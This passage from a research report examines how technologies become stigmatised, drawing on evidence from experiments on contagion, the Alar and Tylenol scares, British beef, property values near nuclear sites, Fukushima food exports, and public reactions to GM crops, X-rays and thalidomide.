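Individual students were less predictable than these averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of all cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

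Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publishing their plan for the analysis in advance. These are the average changes in the rating that the text did not discuss:

| What the text argued | Change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
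| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14, when the theory predicts a rise |

Three of the four predictions held up. People who learn that a technology is dangerous also come to think it less useful, so they have less reason to accept the danger. But learning that a technology is not very useful does not seem to make people think it more dangerous.

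Neither team showed that feelings cause the effect, because neither measured how participants felt about the technologies before and after they read the texts. Efendic and colleagues noted that people may treat "risky" as a word for bad and "beneficial" as a word for good. A participant might also reason that a carefully inspected industry with few accidents is probably well run in other ways. The link between judgements of risk and benefit is well supported, and feelings are a plausible but unproven explanation for it.

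### Once in contact, always in contact

People can also turn against a thing because of what it has touched. The psychologist Paul Rozin came to this subject through research on disgust. In *The laws of sympathetic magic*, Rozin (1990) recalled that he and April Fallon had noticed that a cockroach or a worm can make food inedible by touching it, even when it leaves no detectable trace. He later recognised the pattern in *The Golden Bough*, James Frazer's study of magic and religion. Frazer attributed to traditional cultures the belief that things once in contact continue to influence each other.

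Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff showed in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986) that Americans often behave as if they believed this too. The researchers briefly dipped a sterilised dead cockroach into a drink. The cockroach posed no danger, but people no longer wanted the drink. People also found a laundered shirt less appealing if someone they disliked had worn it.

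Psychologists call this contagion. Rozin, Carol Nemeroff and others concluded from such experiments that contagion requires physical contact, but that the amount hardly matters and a brief touch is enough. They also concluded that it tends to be permanent, that time and distance do little to weaken it, and that purification often fails to remove it.

How much purification helps depends on what people imagine has been passed on. They may think of it as a physical substance, which boiling or washing can remove, or as a kind of essence, which no physical treatment can remove. Most Americans use both ideas, generally the first for germs and poisons and the second for moral offences. Under the second idea, many people would not want to wear a sweater that once belonged to Hitler, no matter how often it was washed.

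Rozin, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, applied these ideas to a real product. They surveyed 2,680 people in five American metropolitan areas, mostly in train stations and other public places. When asked whether they would drink recycled wastewater that had been certified safe, 49% said yes, 38% were uncertain and 13% said no. About 400 of the respondents also rated how willing they would be to drink various kinds of water, from 0 (totally unwilling) to 10 (totally willing):

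| Type of water | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Raw sewage | 0.5 |
| Spring water with one part raw sewage per 1,000 | 3.1 |
| Sewage after settling, soil filtering and fine filtering | 4.1 |
| Spring water with one part of that treated sewage per 1,000 | 4.8 |
| Sewage boiled, evaporated and condensed as pure water | 5.0 |
| Tap water | 7.0 |
| Bottled spring water | 9.1 |

The results for treated sewage are more revealing than those for raw sewage, which it is sensible to refuse even at one part in 1,000. Diluting treated sewage a thousandfold with spring water made people only slightly more willing to drink it, and they were still far more willing to drink spring water alone. We would expect this if the amount of contact hardly matters. The order of the questions may have exaggerated the effect, since everyone had to imagine drinking raw sewage before rating the treated kinds.

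The results suggest that a taint is not always permanent. Boiling and condensing raised the average rating of sewage from 0.5 to 5.0, so many people evidently thought treatment removed at least part of the problem. Rozin and colleagues concluded that only a minority think wastewater carries an essence that no treatment can remove.

Contagion could explain why people in Goiânia shunned neighbours who had been through decontamination. It explains less well why buyers avoided the clothes and rice, which had never touched the caesium. The clothes sold once they had new labels, so the name on the old labels seems to have put buyers off.

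Frazer's second law of magic, similarity, may better explain how images turn people away. Rozin reported that people often refuse to eat a realistic fly made of candy, even when they know it is candy. Resemblance can evidently repel people without any contact. But these experiments concern things that people eat, drink or wear, so applying them to a power station or a city takes some extrapolation.

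### Who is prone to stigmatise?

People differ in how easily such things put them off. In the water survey, those who refused recycled water scored slightly higher than those who would drink it on sensitivity to disgust (2.86 against 2.57) and on aversion to close contact with other people (4.41 against 3.94). How susceptible people thought they were to disease had no significant effect, which suggests that revulsion mattered more than fear of falling ill.

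Peters, Burraston and Mertz (2004), in *An Emotion-Based Model of Risk Perception and Stigma Susceptibility*, looked for traits that make people prone to stigmatise sources of radiation. They studied 198 people and focused on three sources that scored high on a measure of stigma: nuclear power plants, their waste, and radiation from weapons testing. In their model, people's worldviews and general tendency to react strongly to bad things shape how they interpret events. These interpretations produce negative emotions, which raise perceived risk and lead to avoidance.

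The researchers tested the model with structural equation modelling, which checks whether the correlations in data are consistent with a proposed chain of causes. The correlations were consistent with the model, but a different chain might fit them too. The emotions could be a result of perceived risk instead of a cause, as Sjöberg suspected of dread. The role of worldviews does agree with Jenkins-Smith's finding that egalitarians rate nuclear images more negatively. All three sources involve radiation, so the results don't show whether the same people would also be quick to stigmatise a pesticide or a new medicine.

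## Does stigma show up in prices, sales and property values?

Surveys alone cannot show how much people avoid something, because people often don't do what they say they will. O'Connor gave the example of the United Fund, an American charity appeal, where more than twice as many people say they will give as actually do. Prices and sales are better evidence because they record choices that cost people money, but they show the effect of a scare only when compared with what they would have been without it.

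Economists can estimate how a hazard affects house prices by comparing price changes near it with price changes elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, houses beside a railway and similar houses five miles away might all sell for $100,000 before trains begin to carry nuclear waste. If the houses by the railway sell for $107,000 two years later and the others for $110,000, the waste has apparently cost each owner by the railway $3,000, even though their houses rose in value. The method works only if prices in both groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount. A related method, hedonic regression, estimates how much each feature of a house, such as its number of bathrooms or its distance from a smelter, adds to or subtracts from its price.

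### Apples, painkillers and beef

Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to control ripening. In February 1989, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported a claim by an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, that Alar could give children cancer, and millions of people stopped buying apples. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994) wrote in *Stigma Happens* that wholesale prices fell by about a third and growers' revenues fell by more than $100 million, or roughly 10%. Two economists who compared wholesale prices in Washington State with projections put the loss at $130 million and $140 million. Shops did not pass the full price drop on to customers, which made it harder to sell the apples still in storage.

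But the scare had started earlier. Akgungor (1992), in *The Economics of Consumer Response to Health-Risk Information in Food*, modeled sales of fresh apples in the New York area from January 1980 to July 1991. Demand dropped in July 1984, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was reassessing Alar. Over the next five years, sales were about 15% lower than the model projected without the scare, a loss of around $107 million in 1983 dollars. In the model, the 1984 announcement accounted for about four-fifths of this loss. The figures imply that the average monthly loss roughly doubled after the broadcast. Demand recovered fully when the manufacturer withdrew Alar in June 1989.

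The recovery suggests that apples were not permanently tainted. The size of the earlier loss is less certain. Akgungor's model treats July 1984 to June 1989 as a single period of lower demand, so its estimate of Alar's effect would include anything else that reduced New Yorkers' demand for apples in those years, and the study had no comparison city.

The reaction to Alar may have been ordinary caution rather than stigma. Van Ravenswaay and Hoehn (1991), in *Consumer Perspectives on Food Safety Issues*, estimated that New York shoppers would have paid about 30% more for Alar-free apples in 1989. If those shoppers believed the highest risk reported in the newspapers, they were willing to pay about $4 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million annual risk of cancer. That is within the range of $1.44 to $7.65 that studies of seat belts, smoke detectors and dangerous jobs had found people would pay to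 avoid a similar risk of death.

However, that calculation used the NRDC's risk estimate of about 41 cancers per million people over a lifetime of eating fresh apples. The EPA's 1989 estimate was about 6 per million. By the EPA's figure, shoppers were paying nearly seven times as much to avoid the same risk, well above the normal range. Whether the Alar scare fits the definition of stigma therefore depends on whose risk estimate we use.

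Later research did not fully settle how dangerous Alar was. The American Council on Science and Health (2009), an advocacy group that defends the chemical, stressed that an EPA advisory panel had rejected the main animal study in 1985 as a basis for calculating risk. Campaigners against Alar, including SourceWatch in *Alar and apples*, point out that the EPA still classed Alar and its breakdown product, UDMH, as probable human carcinogens. The World Health Organization's cancer agency lists UDMH as possibly carcinogenic. The danger was probably small, but Alar's critics had some grounds for concern.

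In autumn 1982, someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's best-selling painkiller, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Slovic and colleagues counted this as a case of stigma that cost the company more than $1 billion. They took the figure from the economist Mark Mitchell, who inferred it from the company's share price, so it reflects investors' expectations more than shoppers' behavior. Tylenol's share of the American market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 35% to under 10% within weeks. The company recalled some 31 million bottles, brought the capsules back in sealed packaging that November, and regained most of its market share within a year.

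Police never identified the poisoner, but they concluded that the tampering happened after the bottles left the factory. Nothing was wrong with the drug or the way Johnson & Johnson made it, and the new seals dealt with the actual danger. After another poisoning in 1986, the company replaced its non-prescription capsules with solid tablets, and the brand survived again.

**British beef.** In autumn 1995, the British press reported that people might catch a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". According to Kunreuther and Slovic, beef consumption had fallen 20% by Christmas, and about 1.4 million households had stopped buying it. In March 1996, the government announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease had probably come from BSE. Beef sales fell about 40% at first, and the European Union banned exports of British beef.

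Kunreuther and Slovic wrote in 1999 that the science was inconclusive, and that the reaction might prove either a public health miracle or wildly exaggerated. Scientists have since established that BSE causes the human disease, which has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in some early projections. Most of them probably caught it in the 1980s, before the government banned the most infectious parts of cattle from food in 1989. Shoppers in 1996 were therefore reacting to a real danger that had already become much smaller.

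British consumers returned to beef within a few years, helped by lower prices, but foreign governments kept their restrictions for longer. The European Union eased its ban in 1999 and fully lifted it only in 2006. The United States did not readmit British beef until 2020.

### The dispute over American nuclear sites

A company can change a product's packaging or ingredients, but a town cannot easily move away from a nuclear site. The planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain was the main reason for a long dispute in the 1990s over whether such sites harm the places around them.

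In *Potential negative impacts of nuclear activities on local economies* (1994), William Metz of Argonne National Laboratory argued that people's behaviour contradicted their survey answers. They said they wanted to live far from nuclear facilities, but 80% of people in the contiguous United States lived within 100 miles of a reactor. He concluded that the evidence did not support predictions of economic loss, and that policymakers should distinguish fear of such losses from proof of them.

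In their reply, Slovic and colleagues accused Metz of misreporting several surveys. For example, he had written that 12% of respondents in Phoenix wanted to be "as far away as possible" from a nuclear waste store, but one person out of 402 had used a phrase like that, in a word-association test. Metz had also considered it significant that conventions went ahead in cities near reactors although people said they would stay away. But only about 3% of the convention-goers in the survey had said they would avoid a reactor, compared with 23% for a nuclear waste store.

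Their more important objection was that a local economy can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the nuclear site. Living near a reactor also doesn't show that people are happy to do so, just as living in a polluted city doesn't show that they like pollution. Slovic and colleagues also noted that Metz often had no evidence either way, because nobody had done the necessary studies.

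Metz (1996), in *Historical Application of a Social Amplification of Risk Model*, examined well-publicised accidents and other bad news at the government's nuclear weapons sites and found no sign of stigmatisation or substantial economic loss in the surrounding areas. He suggested that people who live near a site judge it by practical experience, which weakens the link between general opinions about nuclear technology and decisions about where to live or invest.

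However, the weapons sites brought in a great deal of federal money. *Regional economic benefits of environmental management* (1998) put the cost of cleaning them up at more than $200 billion and used an economic model to simulate the effects of the spending on nearby regions. Urban areas such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee turned more of the spending into local jobs and income than rural ones. A region could therefore prosper next to a contaminated site partly because the government was paying people to clean it.

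Slovic and colleagues had little direct evidence of losses at these sites either. Their best example was the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio, where the Department of Energy agreed in 1989 to pay neighbours $73 million for emotional distress and lower property values. A legal settlement doesn't measure actual losses, and the plant had contaminated the area with uranium, so part of any loss would reflect real harm.

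Both sides had funders with an interest in the answer. The Energy Department office responsible for nuclear waste sponsored Metz's 1996 work, and the state of Nevada paid for much of the research by Slovic's group. Doug Easterling, who had worked on the Nevada studies, thought the two sides were also asking different questions. The Nevada researchers looked for cases of loss to show that such losses could happen, while Metz picked sites he thought would show what usually happens. Easterling concluded that the effect on a local economy depends almost entirely on how serious the events at a facility are.

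O'Connor similarly thought, in his September 2001 review, that substantial losses were "quite unlikely" without a major accident or a series of smaller ones. He noted that Hershey Park, an amusement park 11 miles from Three Mile Island, was still setting attendance records. He also argued that if a waste store were going to frighten investors away from Las Vegas, some would already have left, because the plan was widely known. Slovic and colleagues had already answered that the store would not open for decades and that most investors do not plan that far ahead.

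O'Connor also criticized some forecasts of heavy losses. North Las Vegas had commissioned a study of a proposed waste route. The study assumed that nobody would build offices near the road and added up the lost business. It also counted companies that avoided the road as lost to the whole county, although most of them could have opened a few miles away.

The competing predictions about an operating waste store were never tested, because no waste has gone to the site. Congress approved it in 2002 over Nevada's objections, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010 and funding ended the next year. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, grew from about 1.4 million people in 2000 to nearly 2.3 million in 2020. Annual visitors to Las Vegas rose from about 36 million in 2000 to more than 42 million in 2019. The prospect of a waste store evidently did not stop the city from growing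 rapidly, though we cannot tell whether it would have grown slightly faster otherwise.

### What house prices show

House sales allow more precise comparisons than regional growth does. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 is an obvious test, since 144,000 people left the area in the following days.

Gamble and Downing (1981), in *Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island on Residential Property Values*, collected all valid sales of single-family houses within 25 miles of the plant from 1975 to 1979. They used earlier trends, and prices 10 to 25 miles away, to predict what would have happened nearer the plant without the accident. In May 1979, completed sales were 76% below the prediction within five miles of the plant and 53% below it at five to ten miles. Sales take weeks to complete, so many of the missing buyers would have backed out in April. The market returned to normal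 within a month.

They found no lasting effect on prices in the nine months after the accident. In April, the average price within five miles was 11.7% below the prediction. They attributed this to chance because the difference was not significant at the 99% level, though it would have been at the more common 95% level. Chance is still a plausible explanation, because the same method had missed the average price by 23% in January, two months before the accident, and by June prices were slightly above the prediction.

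**Waste routes.** A milder event seems to have had a longer effect in South Carolina, where trains carried spent nuclear fuel from foreign reactors to a government site. Kishore Gawande and Hank Jenkins-Smith analysed 9,432 property sales in three counties along the route. After the shipments began in Charleston County, the most urban of the three, a house five miles from the track gained value relative to one beside the track, by almost 3% of the average home value. They found no such effect in the two more rural counties, including Aiken, where the site is located.

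*The long-run impact of nuclear waste shipments on the property market* (Gawande, Jenkins-Smith and Yuan, 2013) examined 13 years of sales in Charleston County, including repeat sales of the same properties, and found that the shipments were still lowering prices. O'Connor, who reviewed the earlier study in 2001, had thought the effect might be temporary, since people could be expected to forget about the trains if nothing went wrong. The 2013 paper is some of the best evidence of lasting stigma, because it has a comparison group and the trains had no accidents that could have harmed the houses.

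**Contaminated land.** Prices near polluted sites often recover after a clean-up. Kohlhase (1991) found that houses near toxic waste sites sold at a significant discount only after the EPA had identified and publicised the sites. Preliminary evidence suggested the discount disappeared once a site was clean. Buyers did not distinguish between more and less toxic sites, which suggests they were reacting more to the official label than to the level of danger.

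Jill McCluskey and Gordon Rausser studied the effect of a lead smelter on house prices in Dallas County, Texas, in a working paper published in EPA's *Economic Analysis and Land Use Policy* (1999). They used more than 200,000 house sales from 1979 to 1995, a period that covered the years before, during and after the smelter's clean-up. After the clean-up, stigma remained only very close to the smelter. Prices may not reflect all of the damage there, because no house within a mile of the smelter sold between 1987 and 1990. Owners may have been unable to find buyers, or may have been waiting for prices to rise.

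The buyers' wariness in the late 1980s may have been partly a correct guess that the danger was not over, rather than stigma alone. A court ruled in 1986 that the clean-up was complete, but in 1991 federal health officials lowered by two-thirds the level of lead in children's blood that they considered worrying, and the state found hazardous waste violations at the smelter. In 1993, the site went on the national priority list for clean-up.

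Most studies of homes near ordinary American reactors have found little or no loss of value. *The Effect of Decisions About Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (Metz and Clark, 1997) found that decisions about storing used fuel at two Californian plants had no significant effect on local house prices. *Spent Nuclear Fuel and Residential Property Values* (Clark and Allison, 1999) looked at homes near one of those plants, Rancho Seco, and found that distance from the plant and being able to see it made some difference to prices, while news coverage had a small effect. *Property values and tax rates near spent nuclear fuel storage* (Munro and Tolley, 2018) also found no loss from living near a nuclear site.

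Reactors bring local tax revenue and jobs, which may hide some of the public's dislike of them in house prices. Munro and Tolley estimated that each extra percentage point of property tax lowers house prices by 4.31%, so a plant that keeps taxes down can raise house prices. Closing a reactor removes these benefits as well as much of the danger. Gomien (2025) found in *Reactor Reactions* that homes nearest to American reactors lost 5 to 10% of their value after the reactors closed. A price study therefore measures the net effect of a nearby reactor, and a result of zero can mean that people dislike the reactor about as much as they value the tax revenue and jobs it brings.

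In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. The accident did not make reactors in other countries more dangerous, so a fall in property prices near those reactors would be good evidence of diffuse stigma.

The results varied by country. In Germany, Bauer, Braun and Kvasnicka (2017) found that house prices fell by about 5% near reactors that had been running before the accident, and by about 10% near those the government shut down immediately afterwards. The larger fall near the closed reactors suggests that lost jobs were a major cause. Boes, Nüesch and Wüthrich (2015) found that rents near Swiss reactors fell by about 2%. Fink and Stratmann (2015) found no fall in house prices near American ones. Germany and Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power after the accident, but the United States did not, so the price changes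 may reflect national politics as well as fear of radiation.

### Fukushima's food and fish

The Fukushima accident spread radioactive caesium over farmland and into the sea, and at first some food was unsafe to sell. Japan set a strict limit for caesium in food, and from 2012 Fukushima prefecture tested every bag of its rice, about ten million a year. No bag has exceeded the limit since the 2015 harvest.

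Fukushima's food prices took longer to recover from the 2011 nuclear accident than the food itself did. The price of its peaches fell by about half that year. Its beef sold for close to the national average before the accident, but was still about 10% below that average at the end of the decade. By then, few shoppers said they avoided the region's food. In surveys by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, the share who said they hesitated to buy food from Fukushima because of radiation fell from about 19% in 2013 to about 5% in 2024.

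Wholesalers and shops probably account for much of the difference. They had found other suppliers in 2011 and had little reason to switch back, especially if they expected customers to object. Much of Fukushima's rice went to restaurants and makers of ready meals, whose customers rarely see where it was grown. Wholesalers had also driven down farm prices after the Goiânia accident, but those prices mostly recovered within months.

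The fishing industry recovered more slowly. Fukushima's coastal fishers made only limited trial catches until 2021, and in 2022 they landed only about a fifth as much as before the accident. In August 2023, the plant's operator began releasing treated water containing small amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The International Atomic Energy Agency had concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

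Prices for Fukushima's fish largely held up in Japan, helped by a national campaign to buy it, although many people had expected demand to collapse again. The heavy losses were in exports. China, which had been the largest foreign buyer of Japanese seafood, banned all of it on the day the release began, including scallops from Hokkaido, hundreds of kilometres away. China agreed in June 2025 to readmit seafood from most of Japan, and the first scallops arrived that November. Two weeks later, it stopped imports again during a dispute over Taiwan.

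These losses are hard to classify as stigma because they came from government bans, and China's second halt had more to do with diplomacy than with radiation. But the original ban covered fish that had never been near Fukushima, and it was easier to defend because people already associated Japanese seafood with the accident. The European Union lifted its last restrictions in 2023 and Taiwan did so in November 2025, but South Korea still banned seafood from Fukushima and seven other prefectures in early 2026.

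### Why some losses last

Losses tend to be brief when the seller can remove the cause of the fear and buyers can easily tell that it is gone. Apple growers stopped using Alar, and anyone could see the new seals on a bottle of Tylenol. Both products had also been popular for years, so people had a reason to come back. Near Three Mile Island, the houses were undamaged, and people still needed somewhere to live near their work.

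When a loss lasts, something usually sustains it. The trains through Charleston were a continuing reminder of the waste, even without an accident. The release of water from Fukushima will take about 30 years, which gives foreign governments and journalists repeated occasions to discuss it. In Dallas, the first clean-up proved inadequate, which made an official assurance of safety less convincing the second time.

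Losses can also outlast the fear that caused them. Once a wholesaler has replaced Fukushima beef with beef from another region, it may keep the new supplier even if nobody is afraid any more. Export bans can also persist, because a government has to decide to lift them and may want something in return. Sellers are especially vulnerable when buyers can easily get the same product elsewhere. British shoppers who liked fresh beef had a reason to return to the local product, but an American importer could buy from Australia.

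These patterns come from a few cases, many of which researchers picked because the losses were famous. The studies also cover very different lengths of time. Gamble and Downing followed prices for nine months, long enough to rule out a prolonged crash but not a small discount like the one in Charleston. There were only about a hundred sales a quarter within five miles of Three Mile Island, so they could easily have missed a loss of 3%.

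## Why does stigma spread from some technologies and stay contained in others?

Some scares spread further than others. Shoppers switched to other painkillers after the Tylenol poisonings, but after the broadcast about Alar they stopped buying apples, even from growers who had never used it. No tested theory would have predicted the difference, so the best we can do is compare similar technologies that met very different reactions.

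### Nuclear power and X-rays

Nuclear power and medical X-rays both involve ionising radiation, which can cause cancer. But Slovic (1996), in *Perception of Risk From Radiation*, concluded from about 20 years of studies that people have no consistent view of radiation, and that their reaction depends on what it is used for. The 2013 ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected show how large the difference is:

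| Average rating | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 20 |
| Benefit to society (least beneficial item = 10) | 58 | 44 |
| Kills many people at once (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Dreaded (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 2.49 |
| Likely to be fatal if something goes wrong (1 to 7) | 5.71 | 3.19 |
| Involuntary (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 3.86 |
| Old and familiar (1 to 7) | 3.73 | 4.90 |
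| Harm is delayed (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 5.74 |
| Unknown to the people exposed (1 to 7) | 3.59 | 3.89 |

Participants wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and were roughly content with X-rays as they were.

Nuclear power and X-rays differ most, by almost four points, in their perceived potential to kill many people at once. A nuclear accident can force a city to evacuate, which an X-ray machine cannot do. Differences in choice and familiarity also fit the pattern, but each is little more than one point. Delayed harm doesn't explain the stigma, because people thought the harm from X-rays was more delayed. Benefit to society doesn't explain it either, since nuclear power scored higher on it.

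*The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) emphasised two reasons missing from the nine scales: trust in the people who manage the technology and direct personal benefit. A patient with a broken wrist knows what the X-ray is for and has usually met the doctor who ordered it. A household near a reactor gets the same electricity a gas plant would have supplied, from a company it may not have chosen.

Radon doesn't fit this account. Slovic noted that the public sees radon, like X-rays, as much less risky than nuclear power, although radon benefits nobody and has no trusted manager. But nobody is to blame for radon, and in *The Psychology of Risk*, Slovic (2009) listed human failure among the things that make a risk less acceptable.

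According to the same slides, most people in numerous studies agreed that exposure to radiation will probably lead to cancer some day. Many of them presumably still have an X-ray when a dentist suggests one, perhaps because they don't think of it as "exposure to radiation" or because the benefit outweighs the worry. Either way, the stigma of radiation does not extend to dental X-rays. Similarly, after Goiânia, people protested against reactors and waste, although the caesium came from a cancer clinic.

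### How nuclear fear spread

Nuclear energy had frightening associations before anyone built a reactor. For his 1988 book *Nuclear Fear*, the historian Spencer Weart studied images of radiation and nuclear disaster in newspapers, films, novels and advertisements. As Crease recounts in *Nuclear fear revisited*, Weart found that most of the stories closely resembled disaster tales from before the nuclear age.

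Weart began his account in 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that the element thorium was turning into something else. Soddy called the change transmutation, the alchemists' word for turning lead into gold, which people had long associated with destruction and rebirth. Popular writers soon described rays that could kill or cure. In *Images of nuclear energy*, an essay for the IAEA (1991), Weart recalled finding pictures of exploding planets from around the turn of the century, decades before anyone split a uranium atom. He concluded that such pictures could not have come from a realistic view of what nuclear energy can do.

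Many early images of nuclear energy were hopeful, and in the 1920s some Americans drank radium water as a tonic. An extract from Weart's book, *Our Nuclear Future*, describes nuclear energy as a source of both hope and fear. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, published in *Science* in 1991, Slovic, Flynn and Layman argued that the fearful images prevailed because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made them real.

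Weart argues that the fear of bombs then spread to reactors largely by association. A 2012 review in Physics Today objected that the connection is also physical, because reactors produce plutonium for warheads and the same mines supply uranium for both. People who connect the two therefore have some factual basis for doing so.

Weart also argued that nuclear energy became a symbol of industrial and bureaucratic authority, so people could object to that authority as a whole by objecting to a reactor. A survey in Slovic's slides is consistent with this. Among the quarter of respondents with the least egalitarian views, 64% agreed that a community short of electricity should build a new nuclear plant, compared with 35% of the most egalitarian quarter.

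The weakness of this history is that films and newspapers show which images were available, but not how much those images influenced anyone. X-rays also seemed mysterious at first, and they soon killed people, including Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally, who died in 1904 after years of working with them. If early images decided a technology's reputation, hospitals should have had far more trouble getting patients to accept X-rays.

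In the 1991 article, Slovic and colleagues added survey evidence by pooling the Phoenix responses to the idea of a nuclear waste store with three more surveys, for 10,000 associations in all. The pooled responses showed the same pattern, and "safe" came up only 37 times. Hardly anyone mentioned electricity, although the waste comes from producing it. Only 232 associations concerned war, weapons or the military. That is not many if the bombs are the main reason for the fear, though people may keep a feeling after they have forgotten where it came from.

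**From waste to places.** In a 1989 survey that the article summarised, people said how close they would be willing to live to various facilities. The median answer for a nuclear waste store was 200 miles, twice the distance for a chemical waste landfill. All of Las Vegas is closer than that to Yucca Mountain. For nuclear power stations, the answers were somewhere between 25 and 67 miles. People evidently distinguished between a reactor and its waste, even if they disliked both.

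Fear can also spread between technologies when the same organisation runs both. The Department of Energy, which was planning the waste store, also ran the weapons factories, where waste had leaked for decades. About 68% of respondents nationally disagreed that the department would promptly disclose accidents and other serious problems with nuclear waste. Judging the department's plans by its record is reasonable and doesn't require confusing nuclear weapons with nuclear power. Between 1989 and March 1991, Nevadans' trust in the department fell, and the share who would vote against the store rose from 69% to 80%.

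Such distrust is hard to reverse because bad news seems to count for more than good. In another of Slovic's studies, respondents rated the effect of different reports on their trust. A report that residents near a nuclear plant had worse health than average received the highest possible rating from 24% of respondents, compared with only 2.2% for a report that the residents had better health than average.

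Even so, the stigma of nuclear power has weakened in the United States. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021), from Bisconti Research, a polling firm with long ties to the industry, reports that the share of Americans giving nuclear plants high safety ratings rose from 35% in 1984 to 57% in 2021. The old images persisted over that period, so they cannot permanently determine a technology's reputation.

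### A forecast about DNA

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic observed that DNA technology evoked several of the perceptions that had made nuclear power so hard to manage, and suggested that it could face similar opposition after an accident. This prediction was about half right, though the public health blog The Pump Handle called it correct in 2013.

There was reason to worry. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had suspended some gene-splicing research at Harvard for several months, after the mayor warned that scientists might create a monster. Companies then used gene splicing to make two very different kinds of product.

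In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria that carried a human insulin gene. Until then, people with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. They adopted the new kind with little protest, and engineered microbes now make most of the world's insulin.

Genetically modified (GM) crops met more resistance, at least in Europe. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived from the United States in 1996, mixed with ordinary soya. By the end of the decade, British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

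The opposition resembled what Slovic had forecast, but no accident set it off, and the accidents that did occur happened elsewhere. In 1989, contaminated food supplements made by a Japanese company using engineered bacteria sickened more than 1,500 Americans and killed more than 30. Investigators never settled whether the engineering or a change in filtering caused the contamination. In 1999, an 18-year-old American, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. His death set back gene therapy for years but did not turn patients against genetically engineered insulin. In 2000, GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals turned up in American taco shells. Manufacturers recalled the food, and most Americans went on eating GM ingredients.

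So the accidents happened in the United States, but GM food met much more opposition in Europe. Europeans did get some alarming signals. The soya arrived just months after the BSE announcement, when British officials had to abandon years of assurances that beef was safe. That failure of food regulation had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the same officials were now vouching for GM food.

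The European Commission's survey *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* asked 30,800 respondents in 32 countries about both medical and food uses of biotechnology. According to a summary by the think tank IISD, *Eurobarometer publishes survey on attitudes of Europeans toward biotechnologies*, Europeans approved of human gene therapy and stem cell research if strict laws governed them. They were much less favorable toward the use of biotechnology in food. GMWatch, a campaign site that opposes GM crops, reported in *Eurobarometer* (2010) that strong support for GM food had fallen to 5%.

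Respondents also distinguished among crops. They had strong reservations about moving genes between unrelated species, but marginally favoured moving a gene between closely related plants, as long as the food had a special label. This fits Sjöberg's idea that people object to tampering with nature, but that idea does not explain the approval of gene therapy, which alters human cells.

Personal benefit explains more of the difference. Insulin keeps a person with diabetes alive, while the first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. Shoppers got neither better food nor an obvious saving. One exception was a GM tomato purée that two British supermarket chains introduced in 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins. As the controversy grew and GM food as a whole got a bad name, the lower price was no longer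 enough. Sales collapsed, and the supermarkets withdrew the purée in 1999.

The medicines differed in other ways too. Doctors prescribed them, the engineered bacteria stayed in closed tanks, and the packaging did not present insulin as a GM product. Since the early 1990s, cheesemakers have used an enzyme from engineered microbes in place of one from calves' stomachs, and few people who avoid GM food seem to know or mind. That makes it harder to explain the difference by medical use alone.

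Campaign groups may have mattered too. Mandel (2005), in *Technology Wars*, counted the risks and benefits that 28 American interest groups attributed to GM products. Seventeen groups listed only risks and six listed only benefits. Interest groups were less divided over nuclear power, with six of 13 taking a wholly one-sided position, although the public was more divided over it. But GM ingredients were already in much of the food in the United States, so determined opponents are not enough to make a stigma spread.

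Stigma can also spread from one medicine to others. Some people who distrusted the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which give cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein, came to distrust the method in general. Legislators in several American states proposed restricting or banning mRNA vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, including some against influenza. The department said the vaccines did not work well enough against respiratory infections, a claim that many scientists disputed. Politics clearly played a large part in this, as it did in European decisions about GM crops.

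### When the blame stays put

Thalidomide had almost every feature that should make a stigma spread. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957 and advertised it as exceptionally safe. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time doctors identified the danger in 1961, the drug had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The women could not have detected the harm, the victims had no choice, and the manufacturer had played down early reports of nerve damage. The disaster was also a powerful signal because it showed that drug companies had not been testing properly for harm to unborn children.

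Thalidomide did not turn people against medicines in general. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within five years millions of healthy women were taking it. Governments responded to thalidomide by demanding better evidence before a drug could be sold. Doctors and pregnant women did become warier of all drugs during pregnancy, which is when thalidomide had done its harm. American regulators even approved thalidomide itself in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls, and doctors now also use it against a blood cancer.

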